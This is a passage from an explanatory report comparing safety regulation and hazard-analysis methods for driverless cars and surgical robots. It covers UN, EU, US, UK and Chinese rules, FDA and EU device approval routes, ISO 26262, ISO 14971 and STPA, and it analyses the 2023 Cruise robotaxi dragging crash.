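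Mutual recognition makes that disagreement more serious, because a country has to accept cars that another country has approved. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A weak assessment in one country could therefore affect road users in many others.

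The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but had reservations. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called them the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. He argued that the real test would be how the cars perform in service, and warned that a car may be technically able to drive itself without its owner knowing how to use the system safely. The FIA also wants the law not to hold users responsible while the system is driving, and says regulators should not underestimate the demands on people who have to take over from it.

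### Approval in the European Union

The EU uses type approval, so a manufacturer cannot sell a model until a national authority has assessed it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical rules and procedures for approving the ADS of a fully automated vehicle, such as a driverless taxi. UN Regulation No. 157 instead covers Level 3 systems, such as the one from Mercedes-Benz.

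Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to sell driverless vehicles for certain uses through a small-series scheme, which allows up to 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends the scheme to remove the limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user, but keeps the limit for driverless taxis.

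The parking rules are much more concrete than the UN rules. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path. Testers place the smallest object the car should detect in awkward spots, such as behind a curve on a ramp, and check that the car stops. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. Regulators can write tests like these because a car moving slowly through a car park encounters far fewer situations than one driving in a city.

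### Self-certification and recall in the United States

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet these standards. NHTSA can test cars after they go on sale and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. None of the standards specifies how well an automated driving system (ADS) must drive, so the main federal check on a driverless car's behaviour comes after release.

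GTR 26 does not fit easily into this system because federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is an argument that somebody has to judge. NHTSA explained in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each treaty member should start work on adopting all or part of a global regulation, or give written reasons if it cannot. Sidley's lawyers predict that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules, but they expect it to influence what American regulators consider good evidence.

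NHTSA is working on new voluntary guidance instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and the guidance may include chapters on safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and driverless deployment. NHTSA plans to publish the chapters as separate drafts and combine them later.

NHTSA is also dealing with standards that assume a human driver. Its *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviewed 81 of them to see how they apply to unusual designs, such as cars with no steering wheel. In Congress, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

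### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has a single national law for self-driving vehicles, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a vehicle needs authorisation as self-driving in addition to ordinary vehicle approval. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If nobody on board is in charge of the vehicle, it needs a licensed operator.

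The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, so Britain will face the same problem of definition as the UN. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on later regulations. As of June 2025, the government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

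China is writing mandatory national standards. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported in June that the industry ministry was speeding up this work. The standards will build on GTR 26 and add more detailed technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4. They will also strengthen requirements for user training and information to discourage misuse. This addresses part of the FIA's concern.

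### One driverless taxi in two cities

Suppose that in December 2026 a company wants to carry paying passengers in the same Level 4 car in San Francisco and Hamburg. The car still has a steering wheel and pedals.

| Document | San Francisco | Hamburg |
|---|---|---|
| US federal safety standards | Binding; the manufacturer certifies the car | Do not apply |
| California permits | Binding | Do not apply |
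| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as amended | Does not apply | Binding; an authority approves the ADS before sale |
| German Road Traffic Act | Does not apply | Binding |
| UN Regulation 185 | Does not apply | Not yet in force |
| GTR 26 | Not part of US law | Not binding; the EU would use Regulation 185 |
| ISO standards and UL 4600 | Voluntary | Voluntary, but useful as evidence |

In San Francisco, the manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards and must recall it if a safety defect appears. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permit to deploy a driverless car, and the state's Public Utilities Commission issues the permit to carry passengers for a fare. The city cannot veto either permit, and in 2023 the commission approved an expansion of driverless taxis that San Francisco officials opposed.

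In Hamburg, an approval authority must accept the evidence about the ADS before the company can put the car into service, and the small-series limit applies. Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless operation, adds conditions on use. The local authority must approve the area where the taxi will run, and the company must appoint a technical supervisor who can remotely approve manoeuvres or switch the system off. The company also needs a licence to carry passengers.

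The German requirements may soon change. Once Regulation 185 is in force, the EU can make it a condition of sale, and Sandhu and colleagues expect it to do so quickly. The company would then have to meet Regulation 185 to sell the car in Hamburg, although EU rules already require a safety management system. The company could use the same safety case in San Francisco, but no federal rule would require it to submit one.

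## Standards and laws for surgical robots

Before a company can sell a surgical robot in the United States or the European Union, an outside reviewer must examine the evidence that the robot is safe. American law requires no such review for cars. Robot manufacturers organise much of their evidence around documents from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment.

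### Six documents and what they require

| Document | Subject | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Risk management | Find the hazards, reduce the risks and judge what remains |
| IEC 60601-1 | Electrical medical equipment | Protect people from shocks, burns, crushing and loss of vital functions |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Surgical robots | Meet extra requirements for motion, instruments and stopping |
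| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Autonomy | Nothing compulsory; the document is guidance |
| IEC 62304 | Software | Follow a controlled process for writing, testing and changing programs |
| IEC 62366-1 | Usability | Design and test the controls so that users make fewer dangerous mistakes |

ISO 14971 applies to all medical devices. The manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies hazards and estimates the risk from each one. It then reduces the risks in a fixed order, starting with a safer design, such as a motor too weak to break a rib, then adding protective measures, such as a sensor that stops the arm on contact, and finally warnings and training. If a residual risk is still too high, the manufacturer has to show that the medical benefit outweighs it. ISO 14971 does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two companies can follow it correctly and choose different limits.

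IEC 60601-1 divides safety into two parts. Basic safety is freedom from unacceptable risk caused directly by physical hazards, such as electric shock or a crushed hand, in normal use and after any single fault. Essential performance is a clinical function that would create an unacceptable risk if it failed or fell below the manufacturer's limits. For example, a robot could have basic safety but lack essential performance if its scalpel drifted 5 mm.

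IEC 62304 sorts software into three classes by the harm it could contribute to. Class A software cannot cause injury, Class B could cause a minor injury, and Class C could cause a serious injury or death. Software that moves a blade is normally Class C, which requires the manufacturer to document the design in detail and test each unit of the program. This process suits code that a reviewer can read, so it helps much less with a neural network. In 2023, the American and British standards bodies AAMI and BSI published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, which covers some of the same topics as ISO/PAS 8800 does for cars.

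IEC 62366-1 covers mistakes that a reasonable user might make, such as pressing the cutting pedal instead of the vessel-sealing pedal. Manufacturers have to identify such mistakes, change the design, and then test the finished controls with representative users.

These standards are voluntary but difficult to avoid in practice. The FDA accepts a manufacturer's declaration that a device conforms to a standard the agency recognises. In the EU, a device that meets an officially listed standard, such as the European version of ISO 14971, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A company may use another method, but it must persuade the reviewer that the method is as good.

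### The surgical robot standard

IEC 80601-2-77 (2019), Part 2-77 of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment*, was the first international safety standard written specifically for surgical robots. It calls them "robotically assisted surgical equipment" because an earlier committee had defined a medical robot as equipment with some autonomy, and many surgical systems have none. Regulators also objected that the word "robot" implied that the machine was performing the operation instead of the surgeon.

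IEC 80601-2-77 applies to machines that place or move an instrument inside the body. Chinzei (2019), who led the group that drafted the standard, gives examples in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*. It covers the da Vinci and the bone-milling robot now sold as TSolution One. It does not cover CyberKnife, a robot that aims radiation through the skin without an incision, or a motorised microscope, because the microscope holds no surgical instrument.

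The standard adds two essential performance requirements, one for the information the surgeon needs and one for the motion of the instruments. If either the information or the motion degrades, the result must not be an unacceptable risk. For example, if the video from inside the patient freezes while the surgeon is moving a blade, the surgeon can't see what the blade is cutting, even though the arm still follows every command precisely. A manufacturer might address this by having the robot detect the frozen video and hold its arms still.

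Other requirements concern equipment that is safe alone but dangerous in combination. An instrument that cuts with high-frequency current can leak current into a neighbouring metal instrument or disturb the robot's control electronics. The sterile drape over a robot arm can make the arm overheat. A surgeon looking into a console cannot see the robot's arms outside the patient, so the standard, as Chinzei explains, lets an assistant or nurse watch for collisions and react to them.

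IEC also defines a "protective stop", which halts the robot but keeps it ready to resume, so the surgeon can finish the operation. A person or the software can trigger the stop, which can also switch off the energy to the instruments if necessary.

The 2019 edition has no test methods for accuracy or repeatability, and no requirements specific to image guidance or autonomy. Chinzei thought engineers needed more experience with autonomous robots before a mandatory standard could cover them. IEC presumes that equipment meeting the minimum requirements has an acceptable residual risk, unless objective evidence shows otherwise. That presumption doesn't much help someone assess whether a robot can stitch by itself, because none of the requirements were written for that task.

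The 2023 amendment, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2023), left this gap open. It mainly updated references to other standards and revised the rules on indicator lights, with yellow for cutting and blue for coagulation (sealing bleeding vessels).

ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* lists a second edition as a draft international standard that will replace the 2019 edition, and voting was due to close on 29 August 2026. The draft's scope, given in IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), now explicitly excludes equipment for radiotherapy, nuclear medicine and radiation dosimetry. It also notes that other medical equipment can be used with a robotic system for planning and visualisation during surgery, but it does not mention autonomy. Manufacturers therefore have no basis yet for assuming that the new edition will set requirements for autonomy.

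### Guidance on autonomy

For autonomy, manufacturers have to rely on a technical report, which contains guidance instead of requirements. The report, Part 4-1 of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), divides autonomy into the four functions described earlier and offers three ways to grade a device's autonomy: a description, a set of yes-or-no answers or a weighted score. Chinzei points out that there is no conversion between them, so a grade means little unless the manufacturer also names the method.

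The report does not equate more autonomy with more risk. A robot that reacts faster than a person, or repeats a movement more consistently, may be safer than one under manual control. According to Chinzei, the report found that autonomy does not create new hazards but can create new ways for a hazardous situation to arise. For example, a needle can puncture an artery whether a surgeon or a program guides it, but a surgeon who has watched 40 perfect automatic stitches may be slower to notice a problem with the 41st. Chinzei compares this with fatal aviation accidents in which crews lost track of what was happening.

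ISO and IEC plan to replace the report with a technical specification, which will still be guidance. The project, listed in ISO's *Medical electrical equipment*, is at an early stage. The specification will use the term "level of autonomy" instead of "degree of autonomy", cover medical software outside the IEC 60601 series, and give advice on software development.

### The three FDA routes

The FDA groups medical devices into three classes, with the highest-risk devices in Class III. Most surgical robots are in Class II. New devices reach the American market mainly by three routes.

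| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show | Usual clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A comparable device is already legally on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the older one | Often none, if laboratory or animal tests are enough |
| De Novo classification | No suitable older device exists, and the risk is low to moderate | The device is reasonably safe and effective under controls set by the FDA | Often a clinical study, depending on the risk |
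| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III | The device's own evidence gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Usually at least one clinical trial |

In a 510(k) submission, named after a section of American law, a company compares its new device with an older one, called the predicate. FDA reviewers first check that both devices have the same intended use, then compare their technology. If a technological difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, the company cannot use that predicate. For any other technological difference, the company still needs data showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA cleared the da Vinci this way in 2000.

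The De Novo route is for new kinds of device. AquaBeam, the waterjet robot for prostate surgery, went through this route in 2017 with evidence from a randomised trial that compared it with a standard operation in 181 men. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it sets special controls for that type of device, such as particular tests or training. Other manufacturers can then use the device as a predicate for their own 510(k)s.

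Premarket approval is the FDA's most demanding route. The agency uses it for devices that support life or present a high risk, such as replacement heart valves, when general and special controls are not enough. A robot for a particularly dangerous procedure could also need it.

### Can new software inherit an old clearance?

Critics of the 510(k) route argue that small changes can add up. Suppose robot A follows the surgeon's hand exactly. Robot B adds a filter for tremor, robot C limits the force on tissue, and robot D adjusts that force by itself. If each company compares its robot only with the previous one, D can reach the market without anyone testing it against A or comparing it with ordinary surgery in patients. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded that the process was not designed to establish safety and effectiveness and recommended replacing it,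 but the FDA kept it.

The FDA's main reply is that new technology must still be tested when a company claims equivalence. The company has to provide evidence on each important difference, and it cannot use the predicate if a difference raises new safety questions. Supporters add that requiring a clinical trial for every software improvement would delay useful changes, including safety fixes, and would reveal little that a good laboratory test could not.

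Lee and colleagues' count of cleared robots gives each side some support. Manufacturers supplied clinical data far more often for the more autonomous robots, so regulators seem to have received more evidence about them. But TSolution One, one of the most autonomous robots in the count, was also cleared through the 510(k) route, so autonomy does not by itself rule out using a predicate device. Even when manufacturers supplied clinical data, the study may have been too small to detect rare injuries.

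The reply is strongest when the company tests the function it has changed. A bench test can show whether a new motor holds its position, but it is much less convincing for software that has to recognise tissue, because bleeding, scarring and unusual anatomy are hard to reproduce on a bench.

### New guidance from the FDA

The FDA's general guidance on AI in medical devices was still a draft in early December 2026. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), makes non-binding recommendations on what manufacturers should include in an application and how they should manage risk throughout a device's life. The FDA had the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

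FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that let a manufacturer make specified, pre-approved updates to AI software without a new application each time.

In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft on surgical robots. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the draft covers subjects including system stability, delays between command and movement, instrument control, visualisation, software, clinical data and training. This gives manufacturers a more specific list than the general AI guidance. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements, closer agreement with other FDA guidance, and answers about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations.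 The FDA aims to finalise this document in fiscal 2027 as well.

The FDA is still gathering views on autonomy. Its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) describes a public workshop, scheduled for 2 and 3 December 2026, on the benefits and risks of robots that act autonomously or that a surgeon operates from a distance. Following an executive order in September, FDA pages may now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which could affect searches for these documents.

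The FDA can also regulate chatbots that meet the legal definition of a medical device, for example because they diagnose patients. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) proposes judging devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on two scales: how independently the device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. This fits IEC's view that autonomy and risk are separate. A device that independently reminds patients about appointments may need less evidence than one that only advises a doctor on a chemotherapy dose. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them and to leave out software that is not legally a medical device.

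### The European Union's Medical Device Regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It places devices in Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Surgeon-steered robots are commonly in Class IIb, although instruments that directly touch the heart or central nervous system can fall into Class III. Manufacturers of these robots need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its technical documents. With the certificate, the manufacturer can apply the CE mark and sell the robot throughout the EU.

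Every device needs a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer reviews the clinical data and shows that the benefits outweigh the risks. Class III devices and implants generally also need a clinical investigation, meaning a study in patients. Companies can sometimes rely on data from an equivalent device, but only if the two devices have similar technical, biological and clinical characteristics. The regulation includes software algorithms in the technical comparison, so a company would find it hard to argue that a robot that places its own stitches is equivalent to one that copies a surgeon's hand movements.

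The EU has been slow to move older devices onto these rules. Some devices certified under the previous law can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, if they meet certain conditions. In December 2025, after manufacturers complained about cost and delay, the European Commission proposed a wider reform that would remove the five-year limit on certificates, replace full renewals with periodic reviews, and make the evidence requirements more proportionate to risk. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must approve the proposal before it takes effect, so companies still have to plan around the existing regulation.

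### How the EU AI Act treats the three kinds of system

The EU's AI Act applies across industries, but it handles surgical robots, vehicles and chatbots differently.

| System | Treatment under the Act | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot that uses AI | High-risk if the AI is a safety component, or is itself the device, and a notified body must assess the product | Risk management, good data, records, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | From 2 August 2028, under the 2026 amendments |
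| Driverless vehicle | Left largely to type approval | The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules | Through future vehicle legislation |
| General-purpose model behind a chatbot | Separate duties for the model's developer | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; more for the most powerful models | Since 2 August 2025 |

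The original Act would have applied the high-risk duties to medical devices from August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone this by a year, but kept medical devices among the products the duties cover directly. The Commission's separate reform of medical device law would instead treat devices more like vehicles, with AI requirements added through medical device legislation. Supporters say this would prevent two overlapping assessments of the same robot. But patients would depend on the Commission to write those requirements later.

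A surgical robot must use AI, not just contain a computer, to fall under the Act. A da Vinci arm that follows fixed rules to scale down the surgeon's movements is unlikely to count as AI, but a camera system that has learned to recognise blood vessels and steers the needle away from them almost certainly does.

The Act's most explicit rules on adversarial testing apply to general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must carry out and document such tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Act also requires high-risk systems such as surgical robots to resist attacks, but this is one of many requirements for those systems.

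If a robot company built its software on a general-purpose model, the model's developer would have its own duties under the Act, but the robot company would still have to prove that the finished device is safe in surgery. Red-teaming the model would not test whether the robot can stitch a bleeding bowel.

### Choosing a route for an automatic suturing step

Suppose a company sells a surgeon-steered robot for abdominal surgery, which the FDA cleared through a 510(k), and wants to add one automatic step. The surgeon marks a line on the bowel, and the robot stitches along it while the surgeon watches. The surgeon still controls everything else. The new step is Level 2 on the scale by Yang and colleagues.

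The company needs a new FDA application because the change could significantly affect safety. It could avoid this only if the FDA had already authorised a change plan that covered this feature, which is unlikely for such a large change.

FDA reviewers would probably rule out the existing robot as a predicate, although it is the obvious choice and the company can argue that both versions are for stitching tissue. They would probably find that the new technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. These are whether the software can distinguish the edge of the bowel from a fold, whether it can detect that a stitch has torn through, and whether the surgeon can stop the needle in time.

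The company could look for a more autonomous predicate, but AquaBeam removes prostate tissue and TSolution One mills bone, and neither sutures. The company cannot combine the intended use of its old robot with the autonomy of TSolution One, because the FDA does not accept a "split predicate". Unless another company already has clearance for a similar suturing robot, De Novo is the most likely route. If the FDA decided that special controls could not manage the risk, the company would need premarket approval instead.

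The company should ask the FDA for a meeting before it starts its main study, since a disagreement over the regulatory route could make the study useless. The company would probably need to test the robot on artificial and animal tissue, then run a study in patients. A leak from a joined section of bowel can be fatal and may appear only days later, so a study that ended when the patient left the operating theatre would miss one of the main harms.

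In the EU, the company would take the change to its notified body before selling the new robot. Clinical data from the old robot could support the parts that have not changed, such as the arms and the camera. The company would need new data for the automatic stitching, and it would have to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties if the software uses machine learning.

If the software only displayed suggested stitch positions and the surgeon, not the robot, drove the needle, the company would have a better case for a 510(k) in the United States. The company would still have to show that the suggestions were accurate and that surgeons did not follow bad ones.

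## Finding what could go wrong

Before a company can plan tests of a car or a surgical robot, it needs a list of the ways the machine could hurt someone. Engineers use several methods to build that list because each method misses some hazards.

### Rating a malfunction

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a malfunction separately for each situation in which it could hurt someone. Unintended hard braking, for example, becomes a "hazardous event" when it happens on a busy motorway with a lorry close behind. Engineers give each hazardous event three scores. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible scores.

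| Score | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Not used here | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
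| 4 | Not used | High probability | Not used |

Exposure measures how often the car is in the dangerous situation, not how often the part fails. Controllability measures whether the driver or other people nearby could still prevent the harm.

The three scores together give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous design and testing. Engineers look the level up in a table, but if no score is zero, adding the scores gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labeled QM ("quality management"), which means the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

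On the motorway, unintended braking scores S3 because a lorry hitting the car at speed can kill. It scores E4 because close traffic is common there, and C3 because the lorry driver has no room to stop. The total is 10, so the level is D. If the same brakes are in a delivery van that spends less than 1% of its time on fast roads, exposure drops to E2, which lowers the total to 8 and the level to B, although a crash would be just as deadly. Engineers could get a lower level by splitting one common situation into many rare ones, which ISO 26262 warns against.

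Controllability is awkward to score for a driverless car. In a Level 2 car, an alert driver might override false braking with the accelerator, which could justify a controllability score of C2 and lower the motorway rating to ASIL C, but a Level 4 car has no such driver. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, call controllability potentially problematic for uncrewed vehicles, and Abbaspour and colleagues expect some systems to move to higher ratings as automation increases.

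The rating also assumes that the fault and the situation are unrelated, which may be wrong. In August 2024, the driverless-taxi company Cruise recalled 1,194 of its driving systems because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). The approaching vehicle or cyclist both triggered the braking and made it dangerous. An exposure score based on how often somebody follows the car closely would not account for that connection.

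### Looking for triggering conditions

ISO 21448 suits such cases better, because engineers who follow it look for conditions that can make a car behave dangerously even when no part is broken. For unintended braking, they would ask what each sensor could mistake for an obstacle. A radar might register a metal sign above the road as a stopped car. A camera system might classify steam from a manhole as something solid, or a picture of a person on the back of a bus as a pedestrian. The engineers then estimate how often each condition occurs in the car's operational design domain (ODD).

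Some weaknesses come from the limits of the technology, and others from an incomplete specification. Koopman and Widen describe a driverless taxi that was following a bus with a joint in the middle. The taxi's software tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, so the taxi drove into the back. An engineer who had asked how the software tracks a vehicle that bends might have found this weakness earlier.

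But nobody can ask every such question. Koopman and Widen warn that much of the danger may come from a very large number of extremely rare hazards. A company could then deal with every hazard on its list and still leave a substantial risk.

A QM rating can also hide hazards. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that engineers wrongly treat AI components with this rating as irrelevant to safety. Their example is a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The software mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

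The event scores S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, so it gets a QM rating. The analysis also assumes the driver is responsible for using the feature in the right place, but the driver may not know exactly where it works and may trust the car's offer. Under ISO 21448, engineers still have to assess the residual risk despite the low exposure, because someone could be hurt and might not be able to prevent it.

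Abbaspour and colleagues assume this risk is too high instead of measuring it, so their example shows that a QM rating can conceal a hazard but not how often this happens. Their numbers show how much protection such a component may need. They suggest allowing one wrong classification of the road every ten hours, which at 100 km/h is one every 1,000 km. Their example of a safety target is one undesired event per million kilometres, so other safeguards would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 mistakes.

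### Estimating the risk of a surgical injury

Manufacturers of surgical robots can use ISO 14971 to estimate the probability of harm in two steps. They first estimate how often a hazardous situation will arise, then how often it will injure the patient.

Suppose a robot's electrically heated instrument touches the bowel outside the camera's view in 1 of every 500 operations, and 1 in 20 of these contacts burns through the bowel wall. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the usual one:

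1/500 × 1/20 = 1/10,000

If surgeons used the robot in 50,000 operations a year, the manufacturer should expect about five perforated bowels a year. It would then consider that number together with the severity of the injury.

The two steps help engineers see what a protective measure would change. If the robot switched off the current whenever the instrument left the camera's view, contacts might fall to 1 in 5,000 operations and injuries to 1 in 100,000. Using less power would leave the number of contacts unchanged but make each one less likely to cause a burn. Engineers can look for contacts in recordings of operations, but they need clinical data to know how many injure patients.

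ISO 26262 scores controllability separately, but this calculation does not. The surgeon's chance of noticing the problem is included in one of the two probabilities, so a reviewer can easily overlook an optimistic guess about it. The probability of a software failure is also hard to estimate, because programs do not wear out at a predictable rate. IEC 62304 therefore requires manufacturers to assign the software's safety class on the assumption that it will fail.

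### Unsafe actions when every part works

These calculations are only useful once somebody has thought of the hazardous situation. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding such situations. Older methods mostly look for component failures, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains, while STPA also finds dangerous interactions between components that work correctly. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical guidance on using the method.

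Engineers first decide which accidents they want to prevent, then draw the system as a set of control loops. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) applies this approach to surgeon-steered robots. A simple version looks like this:

```
                   SURGEON
   hand and pedal    |    ^    video and
   commands          v    |    warnings
              ROBOT CONTROLLER
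   movement and      |    ^    arm position and
   electric current  v    |    camera images
            INSTRUMENT AND TISSUE
```

Commands go down the loop, and the surgeon and the controller both rely on the information that comes back up to know what is happening at the tissue. If that information is wrong, a correct command can be dangerous. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration produced a touchdown signal, so the computer switched off the thruster in mid-air, as programmed, and the spacecraft crashed.

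For each command, engineers then consider four ways it could be unsafe. Here they are for the electric current that the robot uses to seal a blood vessel:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The robot does not act when it should | The current stays off while a vessel is bleeding |
| The robot acts when it should not | The current comes on while the instrument is touching the bowel |
| The robot acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The current comes on after the instrument has moved to other tissue |
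| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The current continues after the vessel has closed and burns the tissue around it |

Next, the engineers look for causes. Suppose the camera, the image processor and the screen are each allowed to delay the picture by up to 0.1 seconds. Even if every component meets its specification, the surgeon may see the instrument as it was 0.3 seconds earlier. If the tip is moving at 50 mm per second, it may be 15 mm from where it appears to be when the surgeon presses the pedal. Testing each component alone would not reveal the problem. The engineers could respond with a rule for the whole system, such as requiring the robot to block the current when the total delay is too long.

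STPA does not show how likely any of this is, so engineers still have to estimate the risk. The results also depend on how well the team understands the operation. An engineer who has never watched bowel surgery may draw the loop correctly but miss situations where a command is dangerous.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes, and included a partly redacted copy of Exponent's report in a regulatory filing (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from the published investigation and draws safety lessons from them.

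The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. While she walked across the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She cleared the lane in time, but oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her back into the taxi's path.

| Seconds before or after the taxi hit her | Event |
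|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| 0.25 before | The taxi's software orders it to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 after | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 after | The taxi starts moving again |
| 5.8 after | Uneven wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 after | The taxi comes to rest |

The taxi moved again because its software had classified a frontal impact as a side impact. The software made this error because the woman was so low and close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. After a frontal impact of this kind, the taxi would have made an emergency stop, but after a side impact it was programmed to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not recognize its position as a place to stop. The taxi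 reached about 12 km/h with the woman underneath, although her legs were in view of a side camera throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

Investigators disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Koopman concludes that it had enough time. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her by braking no later than 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had no time to recognise her. Exponent's timings suggest that the taxi could still have avoided her by reacting when the Nissan hit her, about two seconds earlier, although Exponent thought the crash might have been unavoidable even then. There is less dispute about the dragging. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

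### Which method would have found the hazard?

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. An ISO 26262 analysis might have listed "the car moves off with a person in front of it", but the engineers would probably have looked for faults in the motor or its controls. They would have had little reason to consider that software with no fault could misidentify which side of the car had been hit.

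Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) described the triggering condition as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. An ISO 21448 analysis could have found this condition beforehand, but only if someone had suggested that scenario and persuaded colleagues to take it seriously. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used terms like "insane hypothetical" when discussing tracking a pedestrian through such a crash.

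Road testing would probably not have settled the argument. Cruise estimated that the problem could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened.

STPA is the most direct way to find this hazard. Engineers take the command "pull over after a collision" and ask when it would be unsafe. One answer is when somebody is under the car, which they can work out without imagining a Nissan throwing a pedestrian across two lanes. They then ask how the software could fail to detect the person, which leads them to the area close to the bumper that the laser sensors do not cover.

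This is easier to say after the crash, and a team that had listed the hazard could still have dismissed it as too unlikely. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the taxi should have waited for confirmation from remote staff before moving. The staff connected within about five seconds, but by then the taxi was already dragging the woman. However, stationary taxis can block ambulances and fire engines, and Koopman and Widen note that San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of driverless taxis interfering with its work. Engineers therefore need to list the hazards of staying put as well as those of pulling over.

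### Why a chatbot harm list is not enough for a car

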